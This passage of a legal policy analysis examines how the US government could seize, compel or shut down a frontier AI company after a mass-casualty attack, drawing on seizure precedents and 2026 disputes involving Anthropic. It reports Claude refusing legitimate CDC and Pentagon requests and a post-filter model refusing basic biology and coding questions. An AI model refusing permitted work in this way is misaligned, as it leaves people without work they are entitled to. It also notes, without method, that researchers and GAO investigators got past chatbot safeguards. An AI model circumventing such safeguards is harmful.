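Congress could unintentionally put a takeover in the bottom row. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave a shutdown to the developer. If Congress passed the bill, a President who seized the company instead would be in Truman's position, having bypassed the procedure Congress chose. The sponsors could prevent this by adding a sentence that preserves the President's other powers.

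A clear rejection of a bill can also count as opposition. In 1947 the House voted down the seizure amendment by more than three to one. Senator Kennedy's failed request for unanimous consent is not a comparable rejection, and his bill did not concern seizure.

Congress could also approve a takeover afterwards, as it did with President Lincoln's seizure of railways in the Civil War, and Douglas accepted that such approval could make a seizure lawful. Truman wrote to Congress twice, but it did not act. From January 2027 President Trump would need approval from a Congress that the other party controls. It might approve a takeover after a massacre, but would probably attach conditions.

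A foreign attacker would strengthen the President's case for seizure less than one might expect. Justice Jackson would have given the President the widest latitude to use force against the outside world, but not the same latitude to use it at home. Even if a foreign government had released the agent, the developer would still be an American company on American soil.

### Seizures that Congress had authorised

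Frankfurter counted at least 16 times between 1916 and 1952 that Congress had authorised the seizure of factories, transport, communications or storage. Each law limited the power, for example to wartime, to a fixed period or to cases of prior refusal by the owner.

An army spending act of 1916 let the President take over transport systems in wartime, and Woodrow Wilson took over the railways on 28 December 1917. Under a second act, three months later, the government promised each railway an annual payment based on its average operating income over three earlier years. The government gave the railways back in March 1920. A formula like that settles most of the dispute over compensation in advance, but it suits a business with steady earnings, and an AI company's income three years ago is almost no guide to its value today.

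The seizure of the telephone and telegraph companies is the closer parallel to an AI case, since it put a communications service the public used every day under federal control. Congress authorised it by joint resolution in July 1918, and the Postmaster General ran the networks for a year from 1 August, including more than eight months after the armistice. When South Dakota objected that the war was effectively over, the Supreme Court held in 1919 that judges could not review the President's decision that the seizure was necessary. The Court did not show Truman the same deference, even though he seized the steel mills during the Korean War.

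In June 1941, six months before the United States entered the Second World War, President Franklin Roosevelt seized a strike-bound North American Aviation plant in California. Truman's lawyers cited this as their best precedent. Jackson, who had defended the seizure as Roosevelt's Attorney General, now wrote that his "earlier partisan advocacy" did not bind him as a judge. He also wrote that the cases differed, because North American had contracts to supply the government, its plant held government property, and its owners had virtually consented.

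The government can still avoid the limits of *Youngstown* most easily by getting a company's consent. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* observes that the government is unlikely to be sued over the company shares it acquired in 2025, so long as the companies formally agreed, even if some did so under duress. An AI company with large federal contracts might likewise agree to supervision rather than go to court, and then no court would rule on the President's power.

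Montgomery Ward did fight seizure. The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 let the President seize plants, mines and facilities that produced goods useful to the war effort. Montgomery Ward sold clothes and household goods by mail and in stores, and its chairman, Sewell Avery, defied a government order about union membership. Roosevelt had its Chicago premises seized in April 1944, and two soldiers carried Avery out of his office.

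After a second, larger seizure that December, a district judge ruled that selling goods was not producing them. The court of appeals reversed him in 1945, and the army returned the business before the Supreme Court could decide the case. Attorney General Francis Biddle had told a House committee that the President could also rely on inherent power, but according to Frankfurter, both Biddle's formal opinion and the court of appeals relied on the Act alone.

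Montgomery Ward is the most worrying of these cases for an AI company. During the war, two of the three appeal judges treated a mail-order retailer as part of war production, and it would be no harder to treat a data centre that way.

### The seizure laws still in force

The broadest seizure law would have suited an AI case quite well. Title II of the DPA let the President requisition equipment, materials and facilities for national defence when the need was immediate and he had exhausted fair ways of obtaining them. Servers are clearly equipment, though Clark noted that under Title II the government could take land and buildings only through ordinary condemnation proceedings. Congress let Title II lapse in 1953. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021) explains that three of the Act's original seven titles remain and that its reputation as a law for nationalising industry is misleading.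 The surviving Title I gives government orders priority but contains nothing like the old power to requisition.

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 is still in force as the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* provision, and it does not require a war. The President must first decide that national security calls for prompt delivery of "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or the now-defunct Atomic Energy Commission. He then places an order with anyone who runs a plant, mine or other facility capable of producing them, and notifies the recipient that the order is made under section 18. If the recipient refuses or fails to fill it, the President may take immediate possession of the facility and run it to produce what the government requires. For an order above $25 million, he must first give the armed services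 committees 60 days' notice, counted while Congress is in session.

An AI company could contest almost every step. Access to a hosted model looks like a service rather than an article or material. The government would have a stronger case if it ordered a copy of the weights, or a special version of the model for the army's biodefence laboratories. It would still have to persuade a judge that a file is an article, and show that Congress had authorised the purchase for military use only.

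The company could also accept the order, which would leave the President with no ground for a seizure. He might respond by demanding something the company could not deliver by the deadline. Clark pointed out in 1952 that section 18 applies when a producer "refuses or fails", while older statutes had required a refusal. A judge who suspected that the President had designed the order so that the company would fail to fill it would interpret the rest of the statute narrowly.

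Section 18 also grants the wrong power for most CBR incidents, because it lets the government run a facility to obtain goods, whereas the aim after an attack would usually be to stop a model from serving the public. The government could try to do this indirectly by placing an order big enough to occupy all of a company's computing power, since the company must give a section 18 order whatever precedence the President prescribes. But an order that big would almost certainly cost more than $25 million and so trigger the 60-day wait. The text also lets either house of Congress block such an order, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a single house cannot constitutionally veto executive action. The waiting period may well survive that ruling.

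One paragraph of section 18, written specifically for steel, lets the President reserve a share of every producer's output for military orders and seize the plants of any producer that refuses. Truman did not use it in 1952, and Congress has passed no equivalent for computing power.

The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* provision, in Title 10, applies only in time of war or when war is imminent. The President, acting through the head of any department, can then order necessary products from a person or manufacturing industry. If the owner refuses, the President can seize a plant that makes arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or one that the government could readily convert to make them. The provision has no $25 million threshold or waiting period.

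An attack by a foreign state might make war imminent, though one by a lone attacker with a chatbot would not, and the President would not have to wait for Congress to declare war. The government could plausibly call a model a military supply, since the Pentagon has already used Claude on classified systems. It would be harder to call a data centre a manufacturing plant. This statute also requires that the company refuse an order, and failing to fill one on time is not enough.

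Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which grew out of the telephone seizure, may be a better fit in a war. After proclaiming a state or threat of war, the President can close any facility for wire communication or put it under a federal department's control, with just compensation. The President does not have to wait for a company to refuse an order, and the older industrial statutes do not include a power to close facilities. The company would fairly object that its data centre only computes answers, which other firms' cables carry, but judges might not accept this in wartime.

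Government lawyers could therefore argue from several statutes after a chemical attack by a foreign state. After a domestic attack, they would have only section 18 or the President's own constitutional power, and neither is a promising basis for taking over an AI company.

### What the government would owe

The government must pay even for a lawful seizure. Section 18 and the Title 10 provision both require a fair rental for the plant, and the Fifth Amendment would require compensation even if they did not. The harder questions are who bears the losses while the government is in charge, and whether the government owes anything for the business beyond its buildings and machines.

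On 1 May 1943 the government took over coal mines across the country to prevent a strike. It told the managers to keep running the mines as its agents, fly the American flag and put up signs that read "United States Property!" Pewee Coal, a small operator, sued over the $36,128.96 it lost before the government left on 12 October. The lower court awarded it $2,241.26, the part of the loss that it attributed to government operation. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award 5–4 in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co* (1951). Flags and signs were enough to make the takeover a taking, so a President could not avoid paying compensation by leaving an AI company's managers in place.

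The five disagreed about the rest of the loss. Black, writing for four of them, reasoned that the government had become the mine's proprietor and so took on its liabilities as well as its benefits, even if the owner would have lost more on its own. Stanley Reed, the fifth vote, objected that this would make the government cover the losses of businesses that had long been unprofitable. He wanted it to pay only for losses its own control had caused. Because Black had only four votes, Reed's narrower rule is the safer guide.

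The amount the government owes an AI company could differ enormously between the two rules. A developer that spends more on computing power than it earns will lose money under any manager. Under Black's rule, the government would bear all of those losses from the day of the seizure. Under Reed's, it would owe only for the extra losses it caused, such as contracts that customers cancelled because officials had restricted the model. Both rules apply only if the government took possession. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines to close but did not take possession of them, and the owners had a much weaker claim.

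The leading case on the value of the business itself is *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). The army took over a laundry in Omaha in 1942 to wash soldiers' clothes and kept it for more than three years. The owners had no other plant, so they had to stop serving their customers. The government was willing to pay rent for the building and machines, but the Supreme Court held five to four that the government also owed compensation for going-concern value, meaning what a business is worth beyond its physical assets because it already has customers and a reputation.

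A government that buys a building outright does not usually pay for the owner's customers, because the owner can take them to a new address. The army took the laundry for only a few years, so the owners could not sensibly build a second plant, and the army had in effect taken their customers as well. The Court asked what a buyer would have paid for the use of that trade, and accepted past earnings as evidence. It would not award compensation for value that only the existing owners could have enjoyed.

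Going-concern value is a large part of what an AI company has, especially if it rents its chips, and office rent would be a trivial part of the compensation. Past earnings would be a poor measure of value for a company that had never made a profit, so its lawyers would point to the price investors recently paid for its shares. The government would answer that investors were paying for profits they hoped for over decades, while officials had held the company for a month. The Omaha case supports the government here, since it allowed compensation only for the period of the taking and any lasting damage to the trade.

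A cloud company could have a claim too, if the government took the data centre where the model ran. In June 1942 the government took a year's use of warehouse space that General Motors held on a long lease, and gave the company eleven days to clear it. The government's expert valued the space at its ordinary rent. The Supreme Court held in 1945 that compensation should be based on what a tenant would pay for so short a stay, taking into account General Motors' cost of moving out. The owner of a data centre could use the same reasoning to claim the cost of moving other customers' work to another site.

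If officials kept a copy of the weights, or let one leak, the loss would no longer be temporary. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment and that the government can take it by disclosing it. The developer could then claim compensation for the lost secrecy as well as the rent, and the lost secrecy could be the largest part of its claim if the weights are its main asset.

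## The Pentagon against Anthropic, 2026: compelling a laboratory to comply

A government that cannot lawfully take over an AI company may still try to compel it to comply with its demands. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic because the company would not let the armed forces use its Claude models without restriction. He never carried out the threat, but the government blacklisted Anthropic. The company challenged that decision in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other. The dispute did not arise from an attack or accident, but it is the best evidence so far of how an American government puts pressure on a frontier AI company and how judges respond.

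### Two limits and an ultimatum

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model.

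In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

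The Pentagon answered that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported. If that was true, the two limits would hardly have restricted the Pentagon, and the dispute was mostly about who sets such limits.

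Officials also had practical complaints. Claude had refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence, according to a conservative commentary in PJ Media, *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). In 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix this. Similar refusals could easily happen during an epidemic, because a filter that blocks an attacker's questions about a pathogen may also block a disease agency's.

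On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. He said he might instead invoke the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

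At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the designation, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies began to comply that day. Within a week, those complying included the health department and the National Nuclear Security Administration, both of which would have urgent work after a CBR incident.

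Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. It was based on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who called the company "hostile" and warned that it might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. That morning Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two procurement statutes, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March. In San Francisco it challenged the designation under section 3252 of Title 10, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. In Washington it asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review the designation under section 4713 of Title 41.

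Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction in San Francisco on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. The injunction suspended all the measures before her but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary lawful means. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The United States was at war with Iran, and the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during the war. They gave this more weight than the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). Judges would probably be at least as reluctant to interfere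 during a mass-casualty event. But a shutdown would also hurt the hospitals, businesses and private users who depend on the model, so a company could fairly argue that the harm was not contained.

On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on almost all its claims. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that this definition refers to covert acts, and that a company that argues openly about contract terms is not an adversary. By then the government had abandoned Michael's main warning, because Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Its lawyers also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors.

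The D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way under section 4713 on 25 September, by two votes to one. That statute covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority took "manipulate" to include arranging or controlling how a product works, so the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The majority said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the other law.

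Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the statute covered "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her reading seems more natural, since "manipulate" follows "sabotage" in the statute and almost every software company controls how its product works.

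On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with the full court, and complained that the ruling "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because the circuit had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then.

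For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but other agencies are allowed to use it. A designation like this would do little to stop people from using a model after a CBR incident, because it restricts only what the government and its contractors buy. It is more useful as a threat. After the February announcements, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts, and the company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

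The D.C. Circuit's reading could also work against safety. If a developer responded to an attack by blocking most virology questions, and the army's biodefence laboratories could no longer use the model, the Pentagon might describe the new filter as manipulation.

### How the Defense Production Act works

Using the DPA, as Hegseth threatened but did not do, would have been a larger step. Title I of the act gives the government two main powers. The first, priority, lets an official place a "rated" order, which the company must fill before any unrated order that would get in its way. Orders are rated DO or DX, and DX orders come first. The company passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so a rated order to an AI developer could also move the developer to the front of the queue at its cloud provider. The Commerce Department's regulations normally give a company days to accept or reject a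 rated order, but after a disaster the order can require an answer in six hours.

Title I's second power is to allocate resources on whatever conditions the President thinks necessary. The government used it during the Korean War to ration metals such as copper and aluminium between military and civilian producers. It has hardly used the power since, except during the pandemic, so courts have issued few rulings on what it covers.

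Both powers require a link to "national defense", which Congress has defined broadly. The term now includes homeland security, meaning work to prevent terrorist attacks, limit their damage and recover from them. It also includes the protection of critical infrastructure and emergency preparedness, which covers accidents as well as attacks. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that this "ever-expanding definition" has turned a wartime law into a general tool of presidential economic policy. The sarin attack in Tokyo and the accident in Goiânia would both have qualified. The definition has no minimum death toll, so a mass panic after a small but real release would probably qualify too. On this requirement, the DPA is much easier to use than the surviving seizure laws.

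Title VII lets the President demand reports and testimony and inspect records and premises, as far as necessary to administer the Act or study the country's industrial capacity. President Biden relied on this title to require AI companies to report on their training runs, model weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. His order is no longer in force.

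A person who wilfully disobeys a Title I order faces up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The fine is trivial for a frontier AI company, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

Under the Defense Production Act (DPA), customers cannot recover damages from a company for harm caused by its compliance with an order, even if a court later declares the order invalid. A company told to cut off its users would therefore be wise to insist on a formal order. The protection does not, however, guarantee reimbursement. Two makers of Agent Orange supplied the herbicide to the military under the DPA and later paid to settle veterans' lawsuits. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that the Act gave them immunity from liability but did not oblige the government to repay them.

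Congress has never made the DPA's main powers permanent. Title I and most of Title VII lapse unless Congress renews them, although the liability shield does not. As of early 2026, the last known renewal ran until that September. On 2 September, Trump signed a stopgap law that extended various expiring authorities until 11 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. It is unconfirmed whether the DPA was among them.

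The administration plainly believes that the Act is still in force, since Trump invoked it on 22 October to expand oil production (Frudd, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act To Increase Petroleum Production*, 2026). He used section 303, which is also temporary (Akin, *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act*, 2026). The powers most likely last until 11 December and then lapse unless Congress extends them. Congress also has to settle the government's funding by that date, and Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists another short extension as one of the likely outcomes. If Congress missed the deadline, a President facing an attack the next day might have no Title I powers.

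### Products a company sells and products it does not make

The day after Hegseth's ultimatum, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government's power over the company under the DPA depended on what it demanded. The government has a strong case when it wants faster access to a product the company already sells, but a much weaker one when it wants something the company does not make.

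Some agencies have claimed that the Act covers both. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whose study of the Act Rozenshtein relies on, replied that Congress should have stated such a power clearly and didn't. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, unless the department directs otherwise. Judges have also become less willing to find vast powers in vague statutes. The Supreme Court recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground.

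Hegseth's demand was hard to classify. The government could argue that it wanted the same Claude, with the same weights, on different terms, while Anthropic could argue that its usage limits were part of the service and that it sold no one an unrestricted Claude. Rozenshtein thought neither argument was conclusive but gave the government a slight edge, because the allocation power lets the President set conditions.

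An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend, since a retrained model looks like a new product. The closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge refused because Congress had chosen not to grant that power. The DPA does grant a power to compel, so the government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did. It could also cite the Act's definition of services, which includes developing critical technology. Anthropic could answer that training choices are a form of expression and that the First Amendment bars the government from making it express values it rejects, but courts have not settled that question.

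After a CBR incident, the government would more likely want to add restrictions than remove them. Under Rozenshtein's distinction, an order to tighten the filter a developer already applies to questions about dangerous biology would change the settings of an existing service. An order to retrain the model until it had lost its knowledge of pathogens would require a new service.

### Testing, logs, computing power and a halt

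The DPA would be most useful for the medical response. If health officials needed computing power to model the spread of an epidemic or search for a treatment, a rated order would give them priority for a product that cloud companies already sell. The cloud company might have to interrupt other customers' work, but the liability shield would protect it from their claims. Officials could also order priority access to a frontier model. A version without the biology filter, which they might want, would be harder to get, though companies have provided unfiltered versions to researchers, including for Hong and colleagues' trial.

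The government could use a rated order to buy access to the model and have its own experts test its safety. It could probably also demand the results of tests the company had already run, as Biden did. It is less clear that the government could make the company run new tests, because developers test their own models but don't usually sell testing as a service. But few companies would refuse to test a model that investigators had connected with an attack.

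The DPA is the wrong tool for obtaining chat logs. Its power to inspect records exists to administer the Act, but searching private conversations to find a murderer is a criminal investigation. A court might exclude evidence that the FBI obtained this way. A warrant is safer. Federal law also allows communications providers to disclose messages voluntarily when they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. If that law covers chatbot companies, a company could use the exception to help on the first day.

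The halt is the hardest of these orders to base on the DPA. The government would start with the allocation power, whose wording is broad enough to cover "facilities" and any conditions the President attaches. Commerce Department regulations also provide for directives that stop production of an item or prohibit the use of a facility. There is a wartime precedent in the War Production Board's 1942 closure of the gold mines, which relied on an earlier statute with nearly the same allocation language.

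But the Board closed the mines because it wanted their workers and machinery for more useful mines. An allocation moves scarce resources to where the country needs them. After an attack, the government would want the dangerous model stopped and would have no use for its capacity. The same Commerce regulations allow allocation only when supply is too short to meet defence needs through priority orders, or when priority orders would badly disrupt the economy. They also forbid using allocation to ration goods or services at the retail level, and a chatbot subscription is clearly a retail service. The Act adds that the President may not control the civilian market for a material unless it is scarce and essential to national defence. Government lawyers might reply that a hosted model is a service and not a material, but the limits in the regulations would still apply.

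Officials could instead fill the developer's computing capacity with rated orders. These don't require the 60-day wait that applies to large orders under section 18 of the Selective Service Act. But officials would have to pay for the capacity and find real work for it. If the chips sat idle, a judge would soon see that the order was a pretext. In June, when the government wanted a model offline, it used export-control law rather than rated orders.

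Even a weak claim under the DPA can work if the company would rather give in than sue. Rozenshtein expected that if Anthropic had received a formal order in February, it would have obeyed under protest because of the criminal penalties, and asked a judge for a temporary restraining order within days. He also thought Hegseth did not need to win in court as long as his threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. Anthropic did not give in, but a company under suspicion after a massacre would find it much harder to hold out.

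### Anthropic's claims after a real attack

Anthropic won in San Francisco on three main grounds: retaliation for speech, lack of due process and breach of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the law under which courts review federal agencies' decisions.

To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government must then prove that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin found the motive in the officials' words. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in a post, and Michael held the company's statements to the press against it in a memorandum. According to PJ Media, the D.C. Circuit rejected the parallel claim because it thought the Pentagon had acted over the company's refusal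 of contract terms, not its advocacy.

The retaliation claim would be much weaker after an attack. If investigators had found the attacker's conversations with a model, the government could easily show that it would have acted whatever the company had said in public. The claim would be somewhat stronger if the evidence were thin and the order covered only one company. GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of all four chatbots they tested, so officials who shut down a critic's model and left its rivals online would need a good reason. If the President had spent the week insulting the company on social media, those posts would be the company's best evidence. The claim could still be strong after a mass panic with no proven link to the model.

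Due process normally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it deprives someone of a protected interest. Lin held that Anthropic's reputation and its right to compete for federal work together formed such an interest. The government can skip the hearing in a real emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group is about to move its money. Here it showed no urgency, and Lin thought a hearing would have helped because Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to installed models.

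A continuing attack would be an emergency in which the government could act before holding a hearing. In 1908 Chicago officials had demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they believed to be rotten, and had stopped a cold-storage company's business when it refused to hand them over. The Supreme Court held that the city did not need to hold a hearing first, since the owner could sue afterwards. An AI company whose model appeared to be helping an attacker would be unlikely to get better treatment. It could still insist on a prompt hearing after the order, and the government could no longer rely on the emergency once the danger had passed. Officials would still be sensible to telephone the company before acting, because in the confusion of the first days they might well name the wrong model, and the developer could tell them so within an hour.

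The APA claims would weaken less. Under the APA, a court can set aside an agency's action if it exceeds the agency's powers, skips a required procedure or lacks a reasoned basis in the evidence. Lin found all three faults in the section 3252 designation. For instance, the statute required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures, and he had merely asserted that none were available. The D.C. Circuit, however, called the procedural shortfalls under section 4713 harmless because a proper process would not have changed the decision, according to The Vanguard USA.

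After an attack, judges would accept a shorter record and a hastier explanation from the agency, but they would still ask which statute authorised the order. The agency could improve its chances in court by writing down, before it acted, what linked the model to the incident and why blocking one capability would not be enough.

The President could avoid the APA by signing the order himself, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that he is not an "agency" under that statute. The company would then have to argue, as the steel companies did, that he had no legal power to issue the order. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, but Trump had told his own agencies what to stop using, which is far easier to defend than an order that closes a private company's service to the public.

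## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led to the worldwide shutdown of Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on export-control law, which restricts transfers of goods, software and technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. Access returned on 1 July. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes the episode as the first time the US government had used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market. Officials were worried about hacking, and no attack had taken place, but this is the closest real case to the shutdown a government might want after a chemical, biological or radiological incident.

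### From launch to shutdown in three days

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general release on 9 June with strong safeguards, especially against use for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

Accounts differ on whether the government approved of the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 and cleared it for release (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Axios reported that the administration had tried to stop the release and failed (Miami Herald, *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*). Both accounts could be true, since no single office in Washington decides whether to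 approve a release.

The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks called the weakness grave and said the administration had issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort. Anthropic argued that the finding was narrow and that rival models already on sale could do the same things.

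Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. Wilfully violating such an order carries up to 20 years in prison under the export-control statute, compared with up to one year under Title I of the Defense Production Act.

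Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night, although Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. Its older models stayed online. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that officials had offered only verbal evidence of the problem, and that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

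The government got a global shutdown within hours by sending a letter. This depended on a hosted model that the developer could switch off centrally and a company willing to comply before disputing the order. Anthropic's inability to distinguish American users from foreign ones also helped the government.

### Eighteen days of talks

Turning the models back on took much longer. Lutnick had set no end date and no test for Anthropic to pass. His letter explained how to apply for a licence and left the licensing requirement in force "until further notice", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times.

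Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. Over the first weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models posed the same risk and who could restore access. Ted Lieu, one of the four members, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

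On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes him as crediting "significant progress" in the talks. Reuters counted more than 100 companies and institutions on the list, according to The State of AI. After a biological attack, a government could use the same arrangement to keep a model running for hospitals and vaccine researchers while the public has no access.

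The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. It had also promised officials earlier access to powerful models before release, quick warnings about serious weaknesses and some of its computing power for government research. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

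The government also put pressure on other developers. On the day of the partial release, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary testing scheme that President Trump set up on 2 June (S&P Global, 2026). That threat leaves companies little real choice about taking part.

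### What customers did

Customers learned of the shutdown when the model stopped answering. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, lawyers at Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their systems for anything that called the two models automatically, including software set to use Anthropic's latest release. A company could switch those systems to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, after checking that its contracts and industry rules allowed the change. The lawyers also advised clients to record when access had stopped and which model they had used instead.

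On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government over the order. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion said it had "lost the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

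The State of AI reports that the models disappeared overnight from corporate systems in finance, healthcare and infrastructure, but there is little public evidence of how much work stopped. The disruption was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have depended on it yet, and a close substitute from the same company was still running. A shutdown of every Claude model, or of one that hospitals had used for a year, would be far more disruptive.

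The order also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the two models at the time. Cutting off such testers after a CBR incident could be a serious mistake, because investigators would need to know what the model could have told the attacker. Some of the people best able to find out work for allied governments or are foreign employees of the developer. An order could exempt these people from the start, rather than two weeks later, as Lutnick did for Anthropic's staff.

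After access returned, some users complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding requests would go to the older model and said it would work on distinguishing misuse from legitimate requests.

### How one letter can bind one company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export certain goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. BIS normally publishes rules that apply to all exporters, but it can also write privately to a single company to say that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. Exporters call this an "is informed" letter, and the company must comply as soon as it receives it.

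BIS has fairly often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the breadth of this letter was unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

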